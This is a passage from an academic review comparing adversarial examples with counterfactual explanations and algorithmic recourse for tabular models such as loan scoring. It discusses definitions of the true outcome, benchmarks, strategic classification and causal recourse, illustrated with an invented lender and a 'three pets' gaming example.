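Wachter and colleagues had attributed adversarial images' failure to explain to the attackers' choice of distance and the unreality of the altered images. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Against the first, they note that other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, a change that is visible and as sparse as possible but still explains nothing. Against the second, they cite experiments in which printed adversarial images still fooled the network when photographed with low-quality cameras.

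Their own answer is that the changed quantities have to mean something to the person who receives the explanation. An applicant understands what it means to earn more or owe less. But if a network labels a picture "building", learning that one pixel should have been less red doesn't help anyone understand the label. The mathematics is the same for a list of pixel values as for a list of incomes and debts, so the difference lies in what the entries stand for.

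This favours tables, because someone has described the case in named quantities before the model sees it, and the lender and the applicant use the same names. In a picture, anything a person would mention is spread across many pixels, so no single pixel corresponds to it. Browne and Swift suggest that an explanation of an image could refer to the network's internal units, if those had clear meanings. In their made-up example, a unit responds to hubcaps, and the network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if that unit had been more active. They concede that units with one clear meaning seem to be the exception. Researchers have found a single unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

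An explanation in this sense doesn't have to cite a good reason. If a hiring model would have accepted the same candidate had they been of another race, that fact explains the rejection and gives the candidate grounds to dismiss the decision. "Three more pets" also counts as an explanation in this sense.

This account is weak for tables because the pet entry is as meaningful as the income entry, so meaning cannot separate the fraudulent route from the honest ones. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) has a similar problem. It says that adversarial examples make many tiny changes that people cannot perceive, while counterfactuals make sparse, realistic changes that people can see and interpret. By that test, declaring three pets is a counterfactual, because the change is sparse, visible and believable.

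Freiesleben raises two objections to the view that meaning is the only difference. The first is weak. He argues that researchers who attack tabular models would then borrow methods for generating counterfactual explanations, whereas Ballet and colleagues devised a new method. But they needed a new distance because they wanted changes that an expert would overlook, and Hashemi and Fathi used a single search for both purposes. His second, stronger objection is that some researchers have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any higher-level concepts from the network.

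The best defence of Browne and Swift is that they were answering a different question, which is what makes a changed record explanatory. Their answer allows the same record to be both an explanation and an attack. It also predicts an effect that Freiesleben's definitions of records leave out. If a lender replaced its column names with meaningless codes, an applicant could no longer learn anything from a counterfactual, although the true outcomes would stay the same.

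*Counterfactual Training* (2026), which uses counterfactuals to train models, distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change, explicitly departing from Freiesleben's criterion. Among the counterfactuals whose changes still count as small, it reuses the most altered one as an adversarial example. But in tabular data, a small change can justify a different decision. Freiesleben's draft mentions a lender that rejects a 17-year-old but would accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

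### No term for the true outcome

The objective that explainers and attackers share does not include the true outcome, so an algorithm that minimises it cannot look for the model's mistakes or avoid them. Freiesleben acknowledges this, noting that attack methods generally do not guarantee that the model gets the new input wrong, and that in image research such errors happen more or less by accident.

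He also explains why this accident is so common. Real pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and pictures of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different answer is likely to lie where the model had no training data and is unreliable. Tables have fewer features with simpler links between them, and explanation methods tend to change only a few features and often require the result to be plausible. The search is therefore more likely to end where the model works well, but how often it does is an empirical question.

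A lender could not just add the missing term, because penalising or rewarding mistakes requires the true outcome for records that no applicant has yet had. The model is the lender's own estimate of that outcome, so if the lender used the model's output as the truth, the search would never find a mistake. The lender would need some other information about the true outcome.

Freiesleben thinks that causal knowledge is the best candidate. He proposes that an adversarial example involves a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that unjustly influences the prediction. A full causal model is very hard to obtain, but he expects that partial knowledge will often be enough. For instance, the lender would only need to know that acquiring pets does not make people repay to identify the pet route as a mistake. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) discusses his criterion alongside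 two related ones. Laugel and colleagues require a counterfactual to lie close to a case that the model classified correctly. König and colleagues require that following the advice change the true target, which also takes causal information.

The draft shows how hard it is to define "causally irrelevant". In it, Freiesleben counts a feature as relevant if it causes the target or if the two share a cause that the model does not see. He has suggested that children are what makes pet owners more reliable. If so, children are such a cause, because the application form doesn't ask about them. Pets would then be a relevant feature under the draft's rule, and falsely declaring three pets would count as a legitimate route. In a footnote he explains the rule by having the algorithm treat a change in the feature as the result of a change in the hidden cause. That assumption may be fair for most people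 who have three pets, but it is false for an applicant who has just typed in a 3.

### What "the true outcome at this record" means

The phrase can refer to how people who already have the record behave (the group reading) or to what this applicant would do after changing her record to match (the personal reading).

For a picture, the readings agree because what it shows depends only on its pixels, however someone arrived at them. Whether someone repays a loan depends on the person, and the record describes the person only partly, so the readings can differ.

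Suppose the invented lender sets its threshold where 90% of past borrowers repaid. Among past borrowers with the applicant's record, (3, 2, 0), 70% repaid. Among those with (3, 2, 3), whose records differ only in listing three pets, 90% repaid, perhaps because they had savings or children that the form does not ask about. The applicant buys three rabbits, which changes her record to (3, 2, 3). On the group reading, the true outcome at her new record is a repayment rate of 90%, so the lender is right to approve her and the record is not adversarial. On the personal reading, her chance of repaying is still 70%, or slightly lower because of the cost of keeping rabbits, so the approval is a mistake.

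Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, give the two readings a precise form. Write X₀ for a person's old features, X for the new ones and Y for the outcome. P describes people before anyone receives advice, and Q describes them afterwards. The two extreme cases are:

compliant: Q(Y | X₀, X) = P(Y | X)

defiant: Q(Y | X₀, X) = P(Y | X₀)

In the compliant case, a person whose record changes takes on the prospects of the people who already have that record, while in the defiant case she keeps her old prospects. Fokkema and colleagues stress that in general any effect is possible, and their results extend to mixtures of the two cases. A raise of 15,000 euros probably falls between them. It gives the applicant more money to repay with, but she may still differ from people who have earned 45,000 euros for years. If the raise gave her half the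 increase from 70% to 90%, her chance of repaying would be 80%, and approving her would still be a mistake by the lender's own standard.

The definition in the published article attaches the true label to the record, which suggests the group reading. But Freiesleben's judgment that the woman in his loan example tricks the model by adding pets to the form requires the personal reading. A model that had learned the repayment pattern perfectly would be right about people who have (3, 2, 3) and wrong about her. Elsewhere he comes close to this distinction when he says that an explanation operates at the real-world level only if the changes it describes also change the actual outcome. He also notes that matching a record takes time. An applicant who needs five years to raise her salary is five years older when she reapplies, and the lender may reject her for her age or have a different model by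 then.

The readings can also converge. If applicants learn about the pet question and many invent pets, people who declare three pets will no longer repay unusually often. Fokkema and colleagues assume that P already includes any gaming that happens without recourse. A lender that retrains on such data would see the group's repayment rate fall towards that of applicants with no pets.

Whichever reading a lender adopts, no one can get the answer by inspecting the row, and a single applicant's outcome is partly a matter of chance. Freiesleben's perfect model is easy to imagine for digits, but for loans it would have to predict illness and job loss. The difficulty is greatest where counterfactuals lie. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best possible classifier has its boundary where repayment and default are equally likely, and the nearest approved record is on that boundary. Even in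 the compliant case, then, about half of the people who reach it will default, and the model is as likely to be wrong as right about any one of them.

Freiesleben's best reply is that a definition doesn't have to come with a test. Whether a banknote is a forgery depends on who printed it, not on whether anyone can tell. The definition also works when repayment depends partly on chance, if the lender asks whether the applicant's probability of repaying after the change reaches the lender's threshold. Nobody can observe that probability for one person, but a lender could estimate it for a group by lending to people who followed its advice and counting the defaults.

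Browne and Swift would probably not accept this reply. They say that when institutions use a model's output to decide on loans, jobs or bail, no truth exists independent of the algorithm's decision. That is correct about the decision itself, since approving a loan is neither true nor false. It is too strong about repayment, because the lender sees whether approved borrowers repay or default. The claim holds better for rejected applicants, whose repayment nobody observes.

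### Whether intention makes the difference

Many researchers distinguish the two by purpose. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) says that adversarial examples are meant to fool the model and counterfactuals are meant to explain its prediction. This fits how people talk about attacks, and it does not depend on the true outcome. But the same work also measures the accuracy of the method that produced its own counterfactuals, which are for graph data, to confirm that they are informative and not adversarial.

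Freiesleben rejects intention as a criterion because a definition should be objective and not depend on what the user wants. Intention does not reliably separate the two kinds of record, since an applicant may ask for a counterfactual to deceive the lender, and an engineer may search for adversarial examples to understand a model.

In one case in Freiesleben's draft, the same record serves both purposes. A bank trains its model on the members of a dog club in Zurich and an animal protection club in Ukraine, and the model learns to look only at the number of dogs. It rejects a man with a low salary, which is the right decision for a bad reason. Telling him that one more dog would have got him the loan explains the decision and lets him contest it, but he could also use the information to cheat. Freiesleben calls this a contesting counterfactual. A feasible counterfactual instead changes causally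 relevant features and can guide action. He warns that a bank that offered only feasible counterfactuals could hide a biased model behind its explanations.

Even when both sides act in good faith, a lender can make a loan that it should have refused. This happens if the invented lender's letter mentions three pets and the applicant buys three rabbits on its advice. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word "gaming" for their defiant case because people can follow advice in good faith and be no more likely to repay. Conversely, an applicant who repays both loans purely to raise her score may well have become a better risk. A helpful purpose does not guarantee that an explanation is ethically sound. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that explanations designed to be feasible and actionable also have ethical downsides.

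Intention still matters for blame, but the true outcome cannot show whether an applicant meant to deceive. A lender has reason to treat an applicant who lies about her pets differently from one who misread the question, even if both make the same false entry and are equally likely to default.

It also gives an odd result for a good borrower who lies. Suppose the lender wrongly rejected the applicant, who would have repaid on 30,000 euros with two loans and no pets. She declares three pets, gets the loan and repays it. Under the published definitions, her false entry is not adversarial, because the model's final prediction is correct. Under the wording of the thesis, Freiesleben would have to count it as adversarial, because it changed the prediction but not the target.

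## Do generated counterfactuals reach records that deserve the new decision?

A search that ignores the true outcome may still end at records that deserve the new decision, but it is hard to measure how often, because the records are new. The same problem arises in chemistry. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines a counterfactual as truthful if the model's new answer for the altered molecule is correct. Checking this requires an oracle, a source of correct answers for any input, because the altered molecules are generally not in any dataset. Lenders have no oracle. As substitutes, researchers have used the training cases that the model got right and a simulated panel of experts.

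### Connection to real cases

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, looked for counterfactuals that exist only because of an accident in the model. Suppose the invented lender used a random forest that happened to approve people with two loans and no pets only if they earned between 31,000 and 32,000 euros. A search would find that the applicant could be approved by earning 1,000 euros more, even if no past borrower had a record like the changed one.

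They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the model's decision doesn't change along the path. In practice, they replace the path with a chain of sampled records, each within a small distance ε of the next.

To test the area around one person, they find the nearest training case of the other class that the model classified correctly, and draw a ball around the person that just reaches that case. They fill the ball with random records, let the model decide each one, and link the records that get the wanted decision into clusters, setting ε to the largest distance between any sampled record and its nearest neighbour. The records in the real case's cluster are justified. For the other clusters, they sample a shell that extends to the next nearest correctly classified case, and keep widening the search until each cluster has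 connected to a real case or stopped growing. Clusters that never connect to a real case are unjustified.

They then ran three explanation methods on the people for whom at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified, and tested the records the methods returned.

| Dataset and model | People with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average unjustified share nearby | Justified share of the records returned in high-risk cases |
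|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

(The 0.05% for the iris data is probably a fraction, 5%, in a column of percentages. With an average as low as 0.05%, there could have been no high-risk cases to test.)

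Laugel and colleagues conclude that the risk is high and that existing methods are vulnerable to it, but their evidence for the vulnerability is weaker. One stray cluster is enough to put a person in the first column, and on the real datasets the methods mostly avoided such clusters even where they were common. The methods did poorly on the iris data and the artificial data. Allowing more distance seems to help. A method that looks for the most confidently classified record within a distance limit did at least as well on every dataset as one that looks for the nearest record, and the researchers suggest that the extra distance takes it past the bad regions.

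A logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals. Its approved records all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a straight line joins any two of them without leaving the approved side. The invented lender's score is linear too, so the record with three pets passes the test. A path leads from it to real borrowers who repaid, but their repayment is no evidence about an applicant who has just typed in a 3 for the number of pets. The test rules out advice with no data behind it, but it allows advice that follows a real pattern in the data even if the pattern doesn't hold for the person receiving it. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments which suggest that adversarial examples also pass the test.

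### A simulated panel of experts

Tobias Leemann, Martin Pawelczyk and two co-authors attach a true label to the suggested record itself in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*. They imagine a bank whose model only advises, while a panel of human experts takes the final decision and can overrule it. They think this more realistic than a model deciding alone, since European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. Non-adversarial recourse for a record x is then a record x′ with

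d(x, x′) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) = y(x′)

where f is the model and y is the panel's decision. The first two conditions alone define recourse in general, so every adversarial example counts as recourse, and the third condition removes the adversarial ones. The new record does not have to be the nearest one.

In this sense, a record deserves approval if it would convince the experts, who may be wrong about repayment. Leemann and colleagues call them an imperfect oracle.

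The researchers simulated the panel, with no human experts taking part. They set aside some of the training data and gave any record the majority label of the five most similar records in that reserved data. They measured similarity using only the features they judged relevant. These were 5 of 19 features in German Credit, 9 of 22 in HELOC (applications for credit lines secured on a home), 3 of 5 in COMPAS, and 2 of 4 in a law school admissions dataset. They labelled the other training cases this way, then trained the model on those labels using all the available features.

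This makes the truth computable at any record, but only by assuming answers to some disputed questions. The vote depends on the outcomes of people with similar records, so it follows the group reading of "true outcome", and a false income affects it just as a real one would. It also returns an answer even when the five nearest records are far away. On COMPAS, the list of relevant features includes whether the defendant reoffended within two years, which appears to be the outcome the model should predict.

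If the panel turns down the suggested record, the researchers extend the whole change by 10% and ask again, up to five times, by which point the change is 1.61 times its original length. Suppose the invented lender's panel ignores pets and approves anyone for whom 2I − 2L is at least 5. DeepFool's change of (0.667, −0.667, 0.333) brings the applicant's score to 4.67, so the panel rejects her. The first retry raises it to 4.93 and the second to 5.23, which is enough for approval. Retries would not help if the change only added pets.

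Leemann and colleagues compared three recourse methods with three attacks on a neural network. The recourse methods were Wachter's, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, and DiCE, which returns several varied counterfactuals. The attacks were DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed radius. DiCE and PGD usually did best at finding records that the panel approved. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner often did better than Wachter's method. In one of the COMPAS comparisons, the panel approved every Carlini–Wagner record without retries, and the researchers remark that the attack behaved like a recourse method.

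They attribute this to how far each method moves a record. Recourse methods try to stop as soon as they cross the model's boundary, where the panel is most likely to disagree, while attacks tend to go further past it. Some of the gap may come from the settings. The researchers fixed λ at 0.1 in Wachter's method instead of searching over it, and a fixed λ leaves a record slightly short of its target even on a linear model. They also gave PGD a radius of 2 on features scaled by their standard deviations, which allows fairly large perturbations.

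The researchers state in their abstract that design choices such as the model and the distance often matter more than whether one runs a recourse method or an attack. Their experiments support this for the model but barely for the distance. New distance weights made the records slightly less adversarial, but the differences were not statistically significant on the admissions data, and they call the effect subtle.

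The model had a clearer effect than the recourse algorithm. When the researchers flipped a random 25% of the training labels, a logistic regression lost only 1.5% to 5% in accuracy, yet its recourse became more adversarial on every dataset. This is partly true by construction, since a model that agrees less with the panel overall will probably agree less with it at the suggested records. Adversarial training with an attack radius of 0.2 also helped, substantially on the admissions data and less elsewhere, though it also affects the cost of recourse. Ranking the model above the algorithm is informal, because the researchers compared the algorithms on neural networks, tested the label noise on logistic regression, and ran no single experiment that measured both effects on one scale.

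### The same requirements for explanations and attacks

Most attempts to get better counterfactuals leave the model unchanged and add requirements to the search. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets under identical conditions. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison of five attacks on 11 tabular datasets, using nearly the same criteria as *CEL*.

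| Requirement | Counterfactual benchmark | Attack benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changes | Validity | Attack success rate |
| The new record is close to the old one | Proximity | Proximity |
| Few features change | Sparsity | Sparsity |
| The new record fits the data | Plausibility | Deviation |
| Features with a narrow spread stay put | Not measured | Sensitivity |

Neither benchmark checks the true outcome at the new record. The attack benchmark counts an attack as successful if the model's answer differs from the original record's label, which assumes that the new record has the same true label. Avasarala (2026) points out in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that most recourse methods also ignore whether the advice would improve the true label.

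Attackers adopted these constraints years ago. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lists earlier attacks on tabular data that respect constraints on which features can change, feature types and ranges, the data distribution, and the relations between features. It adds that nobody had checked the various definitions of an imperceptible change against human judgement.

### Staying on the data manifold

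Some methods, such as C-CHVAE, require the new record to lie on or near the data manifold. This excludes impossible or very rare people and keeps the search out of regions where the model had no training data. Recent papers such as *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) use newer generative models for the same purpose. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) estimates how common each record is as part of the search.

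*PAR* (2026), which presents a fast generator of plausible recourse, reports that across methods, more plausible counterfactuals are often less similar to the original record. In the comparison by Furman and colleagues, no method was best on every measure. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, a method with an explicit probability model, almost always changed the decision and produced records in dense regions. CADEX, whose name stands for constrained adversarial examples, produced the closest records, but in sparser regions.

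Their plausibility score also doesn't measure whether a record deserves approval, because they fit the density of each class to the records that the model itself puts in that class. A record scores well if it resembles people whom the model approves, deservedly or not. If the invented lender's model approves many pet owners who then default, the record (3, 2, 3) still looks like a typical approved customer.

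Replacing the model's decisions with observed repayments would close that gap, but only on the group reading. Leemann and colleagues, who did not test this remedy, expect a reasonably good model to agree with the truth more often than chance on realistic records. This modest expectation applies on average over such records, but a counterfactual search picks particular ones near the decision boundary.

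*Counterfactual Training* changes the model instead of the search, training it to have plausible counterfactuals. This cut implausibility by around 10% on three real tabular datasets and had no significant effect on two others. One of those two was Adult, whose many categorical features may have left too few valid counterfactuals to train on.

Adversarial attacks can also stay on the data manifold. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) run the Carlini–Wagner attack on an autoencoder's codes, much as C-CHVAE searches codes for explanations. They score each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of its records that pass an outlier test. The table compares their attack with ordinary PGD when both target a neural network.

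| Dataset | PGD on the record | Attack on the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.8% | 42.6% |
| Phishing websites | 0% | 80.6% |
| German Credit | 70.4% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten digits (pen strokes) | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Forest cover | 0% | 56.7% |

The new attack did better on five of the six datasets. It failed on German Credit, the one lending dataset, where 1,000 records were too few to train a good autoencoder. The outlier test is also biased toward the attack, because it looks for outliers in the space of the same autoencoder that produced the records. As printed, the test also compares a distance with a cut-off meant for the square of that distance. With the eight-dimensional codes used for German Credit, a record would have to lie about four times as far out as it should before the test flagged it.

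Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that an attacker with enough data can produce altered records that look ordinary. It is less clear whether these records are attacks, because success again means that the model's answer differs from the original label. A record that had changed enough to deserve the new class would also count as a success.

### Changing few features

*RecourseBench* (2026) notes that advice that changes few features is easier to understand and to carry out. Neither advantage affects whether the new decision is right. Limiting the number of changes does rule out one common kind of adversarial example, in which every column changes slightly. It also removes unnecessary changes, such as getting three pets when a raise alone would change the decision.

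Restricting the change to one feature still allows any falsehood that fits in one field. A change to one feature is either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant, whereas a change spread over several features is usually a mixture. Leemann and colleagues measure relevance as the share of the total change that falls on relevant features. If only income and loans are relevant, DeepFool's change for the invented applicant scores 0.8, raising income alone scores 1, and changing pets alone scores 0.

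A sparse change can also be one that the person has no honest way to make. In its COMPAS set-up, *RecourseBench* fixes age group, race and sex but allows criminal history to change. A method could therefore return a counterfactual with a shorter criminal record, which describes a different defendant and gives this one no action to take. *RecourseBench* also stresses that the goals of recourse conflict and that no single measure is enough. In the *CEL* comparison, for instance, DiCE changed the fewest features, but its counterfactuals lay in less dense regions than those of the manifold methods.

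### Weighting changes by effort or relevance

If the weights in the distance stand for the person's effort, the search avoids advice that few people could follow. But effort is a poor guide to whether the changed record deserves the new decision. Getting three rabbits takes less effort than earning 15,000 euros more a year, and making a false entry on a form takes almost none, so accurate effort weights may lead the search to change the pet field. Attackers can also take effort into account, and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* cites a proposal that they weigh the cost of each change against its benefit.

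Leemann and colleagues instead use weights to account for relevance. They assume that the truth is a linear function of the features plus noise, and that irrelevant features have a true coefficient of zero. They estimate the probability that each feature is relevant from the size of its fitted coefficient. One version of their optimal weights makes the change in each feature proportional to that probability.

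Ballet and colleagues do the reverse, penalizing changes to important features most heavily. They attribute their attack's success to the gap between the features the classifier has learned to rely on and those the expert considers important. On German Credit, their changes were larger than DeepFool's (0.344 against 0.210 on average) but about half as perceptible by their measure (0.039 against 0.076).

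In the linear case the two schemes have the same form. Leemann and colleagues minimise Σ s_k δ_k², where δ_k is the change in feature k and s_k is its weight. In their attack, Ballet and colleagues penalise Σ v_k² δ_k², where v_k is the feature's importance. If importance is proportional to the size of the model's coefficient w_k, the attack's weights are proportional to w_k². Leemann and colleagues included w_k² weights as a baseline, and these produced the most adversarial recourse of all the weights they tried, though by a small margin.

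To see how the weights work for the invented applicant, suppose the lender puts the probability of relevance at 0.9 for income, 0.9 for loans and 0.3 for pets. Her panel, as before, ignores pets.

| Weights | Change in (I, L, P) | Retries before the panel agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (0.667, −0.667, 0.333) | 2 |
| By probability of relevance | (0.692, −0.692, 0.231) | 1 |
| Square of the coefficient, as in the attack | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 5 |

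Relevance weights rule out changes that exploit features with small, noisy coefficients. They still allow changes to a feature that the model relies on heavily for a bad reason, because the estimated probability of relevance rises with the coefficient. If the lender's past data had given pets a coefficient of 4 instead of 1, the formula would have rated pets the feature most likely to matter, and the advice would have relied on pets the most. Nothing in the fitted model could correct this, so somebody at the lender would have to declare pets irrelevant, as Leemann and colleagues did when they chose which features their panel could see.

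A lender also cannot assume that attackers will keep to irrelevant features. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) rejects the idea that an attack should change only the less important ones. Its example is a web page, where an attacker can alter even an important feature because the source code can change without any visible effect. A loan form has the same weakness in any entry the lender does not check, including income.

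## Does following the advice change the person or only the score?

Suppose that half of the invented lender's applicants own their homes and half rent, and that the application form has no question about this. Homeowners repay 90% of the time and renters 60%, whether or not they keep pets. Many landlords forbid pets, so 40% of homeowners but 10% of renters have three or more pets. For 1,000 applicants, the numbers are as follows.

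| | With three or more pets | Of these, repay | With fewer pets | Of these, repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 homeowners | 200 | 180 | 300 | 270 |
| 500 renters | 50 | 30 | 450 | 270 |
| All applicants | 250 | 210 (84%) | 750 | 540 (72%) |

A model that learns from these people will give pets a positive weight, and as a prediction that is correct. But if the lender handed three rabbits to every applicant, 75% of them would repay, exactly as many as before. Causal modelling has a notation for the difference, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

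Pr(repay | three pets) = 84%

Pr(repay | do(three pets)) = 75%

The upper line is the repayment rate among people who already have the pets, and the lower line is the rate among people after they receive pets. A renter who buys three rabbits still has a 60% chance of repaying.

Buying the rabbits is gaming, which means changing a record so that the score rises while the true outcome stays as it was. Improvement means changing one's situation so that the true outcome becomes more likely. Repaying two loans is probably improvement, since it leaves the applicant with more money each month. (Whether "the true outcome" belongs to the record or to the person was in dispute earlier. Gaming and improvement both concern the person.)

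### A published rule and a best response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a two-player game. In its example, a school notices that pupils with many books at home do well. If the school selects on the number of books, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

One player, the Jury, publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each record. The other player, the Contestant, has a record x and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant picks the best response, the record y that maximises

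f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant moves to the accepted record that costs least to reach if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays put. The Jury wants a rule that gives the right answers after Contestants have responded to it.

Suppose, in the invented case, that a rabbit costs 0.5 on this scale, that each applicant can afford up to three, and that nobody has time to change anything else. The applicant with a score of −3 buys three and gets the loan, and everyone else who scores between −3 and 0 buys enough to get one too. The lender can undo this by raising its threshold from 0 to 3. Someone who started at −0.5 would now need four rabbits, at a cost of 2, and can't afford them. Someone who started at 0 buys three and is approved. The lender ends up approving the same people as before anyone knew about the pets, but everyone who started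 between 0 and 3 has had to buy rabbits to get a loan they would have got anyway.

Fokkema and colleagues prove a similar result for recourse. If following the advice doesn't change anyone's chance of repaying, and the lender can shift its decision boundary to cancel the effect, then the lender's lowest achievable error rate is the same with recourse as without it. The advice only makes people put in extra effort.

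Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the Jury's best rule when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a move is essentially a value set by the new state minus a value set by the old one, as with books. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a locally optimal rule is hard to find.

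A more basic limitation of the game for lending is that the Jury's payoff depends on the true class of the Contestant's original record, so no change the Contestant makes can count as real improvement. The game treats an applicant who repays both her loans as gaming the rule, just like one who buys rabbits.

### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop that assumption. They keep the best response and add a causal model, which specifies which quantities influence which others. They define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

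I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the true outcome and E is the average over the population. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise they classify it as encouraging gaming. The average can hide a good deal. A rule that leads a tenth of applicants to pay off debts and the rest to buy rabbits encourages improvement by this definition, while a rule to which nobody responds counts as encouraging gaming.

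The running example is a company that prefers to hire programmers who contribute to open-source projects. This rule improves applicants if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers are just more likely to contribute, the rule increases contributions without improving skill. The company's past data may look the same in both cases.

Their main theorem shows that nobody can reliably design rules that encourage improvement without settling such causal questions. Suppose a procedure takes past data and a cost function, and returns such a rule or reports failure if none exists. Suppose also that two quantities, A and B, are linked, but it is unknown which causes the other. Treat B as the outcome, and set the costs so that people will change only A. If A causes B, changing A can raise B, and the procedure returns a rule. If B causes A, changing A cannot affect B, and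 the procedure reports failure. Running the procedure once for each link therefore reveals the direction of every arrow in the causal model. Those directions generally can't be determined from past data alone, so the procedure must have used causal knowledge from another source, such as an experiment.

The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. This holds in a broad family of models where random noise is added to the effect of the causes, but it can fail. If Y is X multiplied by a random number that averages zero, X influences Y but no choice of X raises Y on average. The theorem applies only to procedures that work on every problem they receive. A lender could still find a good incentive by luck, but it couldn't tell from its old data that it had.

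One might conclude that a lender should simply score only the causes of repayment. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. Let X cause Y and Y cause Z, with each step adding some noise, and let the rule reward only Z. In lending, X might be careful budgeting, Y reliability in paying debts and Z a credit rating. The cost of changing X by a and Z by b is

½(c₁₁a² + 2c₁₂ab + c₂₂b²)

with the c's scaled so that c₁₁c₂₂ − c₁₂² = 1. The best response is a = −c₁₂ and b = c₁₁. If c₁₂ is 0, people raise Z alone and nobody's Y improves. If c₁₁ = 1.25, c₁₂ = −0.5 and c₂₂ = 1, changing both together is cheaper than changing Z alone, so people also raise X by 0.5, and Y rises by 0.5 on average. A rule that rewards only an effect can therefore improve people, provided that the easiest way to get the effect is through the cause. Judging a rule takes knowledge of people's costs as well as of causes.

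### Advice that aims at the outcome

A lender can also keep its model and change the advice. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) give the example of a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops suppress a symptom and may get a visitor past the model without making them less infectious, while vaccination lowers the risk of infection. Counterfactual explanations can recommend the cough drops, and so can the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues, which accounts for how features affect one another but aims only to change the model's decision.

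ICR looks for the cheapest action a that makes the good outcome likely enough:

minimise cost(a, x) subject to γ(a) ≥ γ̄, where γ(a) = Pr(Y = 1 after do(a), given x)

Here x is the person's present record and γ̄ is the target probability, such as 90%. The constraint does not include the model's decision. Suppose the invented lender's causal model puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 70% now, 80% after a raise of 15,000 euros, 92% after repaying both loans and 70% after buying three rabbits. With a target of 90%, ICR advises her to repay the loans, although the raise is nearer and buying the rabbits takes less effort.

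König and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that it protects the applicant. If a lender promises to honour advice that doesn't improve applicants, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no such promise, an applicant may follow the advice and find that the lender has since retrained its model and the change no longer helps her. A real improvement would count under any accurate model. ICR isn't meant to explain the decision, so they recommend also showing ordinary counterfactuals to anyone who wants to contest a decision that depended on, say, their country of origin.

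The applicant still needs to know that the lender will approve her. König and colleagues prove that, with a suitable predictor, the chance of acceptance η satisfies

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the score above which the lender accepts. The predictor must give people who take the action an average score equal to γ, their chance of a good outcome. The bound then follows quickly. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so γ can be no more than η + (1 − η)t, and rearranging gives the formula. With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, acceptance has a probability of at least 0.9.

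The guarantee is much weaker for a strict lender. The hypothetical lender approves people whose chance of repaying is at least 90%, so t is 0.9. An applicant with γ at 0.95 is then guaranteed only a 0.5 probability of acceptance. If γ is 0.92, the figure for repaying both loans, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.2. These are lower bounds, so an applicant's real chance may be higher.

The method also needs a lot of causal knowledge, in one of two forms:

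| | What the lender must know | What γ describes | Predictor that supports the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual version | Every causal mechanism, as equations with their noise | This person, given her whole record | A special one that uses her old record, her action and her new record |
| Subgroup version | Which variables cause which, with no hidden common causes | People who share the features that the action does not affect | The best ordinary model of past data |

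An ordinary model is enough in the subgroup version because ICR recommends changes only to causes of the outcome. These changes do not alter the relation between record and outcome if there are no hidden common causes and past data include people similar to those who have followed the advice. The invented lender fails the first condition because home ownership affects both pets and repayment and is not on the form. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), which compares ICR with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, notes that the average effects used in the subgroup version are less accurate than individual ones.

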